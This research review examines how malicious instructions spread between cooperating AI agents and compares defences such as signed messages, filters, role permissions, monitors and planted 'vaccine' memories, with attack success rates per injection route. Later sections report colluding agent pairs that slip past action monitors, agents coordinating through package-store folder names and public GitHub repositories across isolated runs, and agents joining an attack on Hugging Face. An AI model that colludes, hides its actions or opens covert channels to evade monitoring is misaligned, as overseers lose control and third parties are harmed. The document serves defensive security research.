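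This supports the sceptical view that attackers have little reason to use agents for the difficult parts of an attack. Shai-Hulud 2.0, a conventional worm from November 2025, compromised 796 software packages with more than 20 million weekly downloads in total. It copied itself without persuading a model, and could erase a user's home directory if its other functions failed. An attack through agents has to work across different models, permissions and approval rules, and the attacker can't easily test it against all of them.

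There are strong reasons to doubt that agents will infect one another in a long chain from company to company. Those reasons apply less to a compromised skill or update that many companies share, because it can reach them without any agent passing it on. Compromised agents at those companies may also do things that ordinary malware can't, such as working out which files matter in an unfamiliar system. Nobody has measured how often the same planted instruction would work at different companies. A good first step would be Matsuoka's proposal to test whether an instruction still works when the model, tools and approval rules change.

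## Defences tested on whole groups of agents

A defence for a team of agents has to limit how far a malicious instruction spreads without stopping the agents from working together. Researchers have tested several defences on whole groups, but only some studies also measured the effect on useful work.

### Fourteen routes into a six-agent team

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy built a team of six agents that analyses companies' financial filings. An orchestrator splits up the job and combines the results. The other five agents retrieve documents, run code, analyse data, check compliance with regulations and write the output. The attacker controls something that one of the agents reads, but doesn't control any of the agents. An attack succeeds if the target agent does something outside its permitted role.

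The researchers tested 14 routes into the team, with 50 attack texts for each. The agents' system prompts already told them to reject unauthorised requests.

| Where the attack enters | Success rate by route | Average |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Overriding the agent's instructions 22%, posing as the system 18%, changing the task midway 16% | 19% |
| Tool results | Poisoned documents 48%, replies from outside services 44%, tool descriptions 42%, altered data formats 38% | 43% |
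| Messages between agents | Instructions in an agent's answer 36%, imitation system messages 34%, long answers that crowd out the receiver's rules 28%, requests outside the normal chain of delegation 26% | 31% |
| Orchestrator's decisions | Sending work to the wrong agent 32%, corrupting the combined result 28%, keeping a job from ending 24% | 28% |

Tool results were the most dangerous because the agents that retrieve documents and run code read a lot of outside text, where an instruction is easy to hide.

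The team ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3 70B, all now old models. The table gives the highest rate among the three for each route, so a team running any one of them may do better overall than these rates. With 50 attempts per route, the rates are also imprecise; the 48% for poisoned documents, for example, is compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 62%.

### What each defence contributed

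Paul and Nandy added four defences, all of which work outside the model:

- **Signed messages.** Each message carries a cryptographic signature and a record of which agents and tasks contributed to it. Agents set aside anything unsigned.
- **Filters between agents.** Software checks everything that enters or leaves an agent for the wrong format, excessive length, and text that looks like an instruction.
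- **Permissions by role.** The retrieval agent can search documents but can't run code, for example, whatever its instructions tell it to do.
- **Traffic monitoring.** A separate agent compares messages with the expected workflow and flags unusual recipients, volumes or sequences.

The researchers tested each defence alone and then all four together. The last column below averages the results over the 14 routes.

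| Defence | User's request | Tool results | Messages | Orchestrator | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21% |
| Filters | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18% |
| Permissions | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26% |
| Traffic monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 22% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

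The paper reports that all four defences together cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Its figures for the four categories average 3.2%, so one of the numbers must be wrong, but the fall is large either way. No defence alone got the rate below 18%, because each barely reduced it in at least one category.

The paper's account of what each defence contributed is less convincing. It credits signatures with stopping three of the four message routes, but if the fourth had stayed at 28%, the average for messages couldn't have fallen below 7%. The filters include a length limit aimed at that fourth route, yet they made no difference to the results for messages.

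The success of signatures is also surprising because an agent that has accepted a malicious instruction can still sign its messages. This is why Wu and colleagues warn that checking the sender isn't enough. Perhaps most of the test messages lacked a valid signature, or the record of contributors showed that they were malicious.

### Delay, false alarms and adaptive attackers

The four defences added 225 milliseconds (4.7%) to a job that took 4.8 seconds. The paper doesn't report how much money they cost or how many legitimate tasks failed because of them.

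The filter's instruction detector has a false-alarm rate of 2.3% per message. A typical job involves 15 messages between agents, so if false alarms are independent, about 30% of jobs will have at least one. Whether this matters depends on whether the agents can recover, for example by rewording the message.

The researchers refined their attack texts to get past the system prompts, then used the same texts against all four defences. They acknowledge that attackers who adapt to a defence may do better, and cite a review in which such attackers beat leading defences more than 85% of the time. Permissions should hold up best, because an attack text can't give an agent a tool that the software withholds.

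### Planted memories and lost cooperation

According to Wu and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, 2025) found that defences which reduce the spread of malicious instructions can also impair collaboration. Measurements of delay and false alarms don't capture this drawback.

In the simulation, an attacker compromises one agent in a team with a shared goal, and the malicious instruction can then spread to the others. The study tested two defences. One added safety instructions to the agents' system prompts. The other, which the researchers call a vaccine, gave agents a false memory of receiving a malicious instruction and handling it safely. Each defence had a passive version, which only encouraged agents to refuse malicious instructions, and an active version, which also encouraged them to act against the spread.

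The researchers scored security by how often the team avoided the outcome the attacker wanted, and cooperation by how often agents accepted unusual but harmless requests. With some models, the safest agents also turned down more of the harmless requests.

This makes sense because an agent can't always tell an odd request from a malicious one. The test used requests chosen for being unusual, so it may overstate the drawback for routine work. The drawback would matter most in teams whose members often have to improvise. The one-paragraph warning against mind viruses may have a similar drawback.

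*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing attacks and defences under the same conditions, is the nearest retest on newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It tested safety instructions but not planted memories, and it measured completed tasks, not willingness to accept unusual requests. In a test where several agents fixed bugs in the same codebase, only one of four defences measurably reduced the share of bugs fixed. That defence uses a second, isolated model to summarise tool results before the main agent sees them. The share fell by 9.2 percentage points because the summaries left out useful information.

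A monitor that checked every action blocked at least one harmless action in 28% of the attack-free tasks. The agents tried again, and the team got about as much done as before. So a defence can disrupt ordinary work very little on newer models, but it's still unclear whether planted memories would make these models less cooperative.

### One compromised agent and a colluding pair

Hagag and colleagues used the same codebase to compare two threats. In one, a single compromised agent secretly added security flaws. In the other, two agents worked together to do harm, as the researchers had set them up to do.

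| Defence | Attack success, one compromised agent | Attack success, colluding pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Safety instructions | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor that judges each action | 12% | 30% |
| Monitor that also remembers earlier actions | 12% | 34% |
| Isolated model that summarises tool results | 48% | 24% |

Each monitor stopped most attacks by a single agent, but neither measurably helped against the pair. The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers' explanation is that each colluding agent's actions can look harmless on their own. To catch such attacks, a monitor would have to consider the combined effect of both agents' changes.

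These results probably overstate how well the defences work, because the attacks used fixed templates. Making the monitor less strict removed the false alarms but let the single agent succeed 30% of the time.

### When a partial defence is enough

A defence that misses some attacks can still stop an outbreak, because spread grows only when p × k (the infection rate times the number of new agents contacted) is above 1. The break-even number of contacts is therefore

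k = 1/p

If p, the chance that a contact produces a new case, were equal to the success rates in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, the four defences would cut it from 0.312 to 0.042. The break-even number, which is how many contacts an affected agent needs to produce one new case on average, would rise from about 3 to about 24. In a team of six, an affected agent that contacted all five colleagues would produce an average of 1.56 new cases without the defences and 0.21 with them, so the defences would make the spread die out.

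This assumes a single round of contacts. In the repeated-contact model from *AgentWorm*, with five contacts per cycle, the defences reduce the share of infected agents that operators must clean each cycle to end an outbreak from 61% to 17%. If operators cleaned only 5% per cycle, the infected share of all agents would still settle at about 73%, compared with 95% without the defences. A large cut in p can therefore fail to end an outbreak if nobody cleans infected agents.

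The success rate in a set of tests is also only a rough proxy for p. Paul and Nandy counted an attack as successful if one agent acted outside its role, even if that agent didn't pass the instruction on.

The success rate for messages alone is more relevant than the average over all 14 routes, because an attack may enter through a document but usually has to reach the next agent in a message. That rate fell from 31% to 1.2%, which would raise the break-even number from about 3 to about 83. If the figure for signatures is reliable, this makes the defences look better. On the other hand, a worm repeats one attack, and an attacker would choose one that works better than average.

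Agents also vary widely in how many contacts they have. In the larger simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the most prolific 20% of infected assistants caused 69% of transmissions. Each of the three largest spreaders was the assistant whose files the others read most in its run. A company could therefore get more protection for its money by checking the files of its most widely read agents first.

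### Where a defence acts

Choosing a resistant model can matter more than adding a defence. When Hagag and colleagues gave harmful requests to single browser agents, attacks succeeded 27% of the time with Llama 70B and never with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But attacks on one Qwen model succeeded 17% of the time when it worked alone and 36% when it worked in a team under an orchestrator. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), an earlier study by three of the same researchers, found that teams of specialists could be up to 3.8 times as vulnerable even though they did ordinary work more accurately. A company that compared teams only on accuracy could easily pick the less safe one.

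Better models also make attacks more expensive to develop. *Share-Borne AI Virus* needed 4,002 test jobs to find an attack that spread reliably on GPT-5.6 Luna. It stopped testing Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, and does not treat that as evidence that Grok is immune. Training against self-copying attacks, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, should raise the cost further.

Lee and Tiwari's message labels act between agents, as do the filters and monitors described above. How well some of these defences work depends heavily on the model they protect. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them after three rounds of messages between agents. One, an inspector that reviews messages, cut the success rate of misleading prompts on common-sense questions from 59% to 27% with GPT-4o-mini, but only from 79% to 76% with Qwen3-235B.

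The paper's own defence looks for infected agents as well as the original attackers. It tracks changes in what each agent writes and uses the fact that an infected agent must have been in contact with a source of the attack. It then replaces suspected attackers with copies of a clean agent and corrects the replies of infected ones. Across both models and five sets of tests, this cut average attack success from about 43% to 10%. Dealing only with the attackers worked less well, because the agents they had already persuaded kept spreading the message.

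Another option is to give several agents the same subtask and use the answer that most of them agree on. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) compares the answers by meaning and chooses the one closest to a large group of the others. This method resisted attacks designed to defeat it, and it reduced quality only slightly when there was no attack. However, the company has to pay for several agents per subtask, and most of them must be uncompromised, which is a risky assumption when they are copies of one model reading the same poisoned document.

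The *Share-Borne AI Virus* study tested a classifier that checks an assistant's memories for instructions from anyone other than the user. It flagged every infected memory from the study's main attack, but also 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. Cleaning the memory doesn't end an outbreak, because infected files remain in circulation and can reinfect the assistant. One file was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it. RTW-A, the defence against returning instructions, instead limits what an agent can do after reading such a file.

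Limiting agents' permissions reduces the damage from an attack more than it reduces the spread. In the six-agent team, restricting tools by role made no difference to attacks through messages, because agents still had to talk to one another.

Defences in shared infrastructure aim to remove channels that agents were never supposed to have. Wu and colleagues recommend checking for these by writing a fresh piece of text in one supposedly isolated run and seeing whether another run can read it. The check should also cover runs at different times, since a shared file or website can connect those too. Removing these channels doesn't depend on recognising an attack, but it can't protect agents that need to communicate to do their jobs.

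### When nobody planted the instruction

Filters for planted text do little when agents develop the unwanted aim themselves, because no outside instruction enters the system. The first agent on the July message board asked for ideas about a task it was stuck on. A filter might have flagged that message, but agents working in a team constantly make similar requests. Signatures wouldn't have helped either, because the messages came from the agents themselves, some of which began signing them to guard against impostors.

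The traffic monitor in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* would be a better fit, since agents that are supposed to work alone shouldn't be exchanging any messages. But it covers the official message system, and the July agents wrote to one another in the folder names of a package store. Majority voting could have made things worse by selecting the harmful choice, since nearly all the agents that had been on the board for hours joined the attack on Hugging Face.

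Anthropic's models have coordinated like this, as well as OpenAI's. Anderson describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs. Some used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. Isolating the runs from each other inside the institute's own systems wouldn't have stopped the agents from communicating through a public website.

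Monitoring what agents do is more promising than looking for planted text, although Anderson argues that adding another AI grader won't solve the problem. If training still rewards the behaviour the grader is meant to catch, models will be under pressure to hide it or collude to evade the grader. Anderson recommends a monitor from a different model family, because copies of one model can go wrong in the same way.

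The remaining defences can be used without knowing where the aim came from. Examples include tighter permissions, fewer shared channels and a rule that staff pause a run after a serious alert. OpenAI's remedies after July include all three. Wu and colleagues propose measuring how much each kind of defence contributes by comparing matched groups of agents that have better training, stronger isolation, both or neither. They haven't yet run this experiment.
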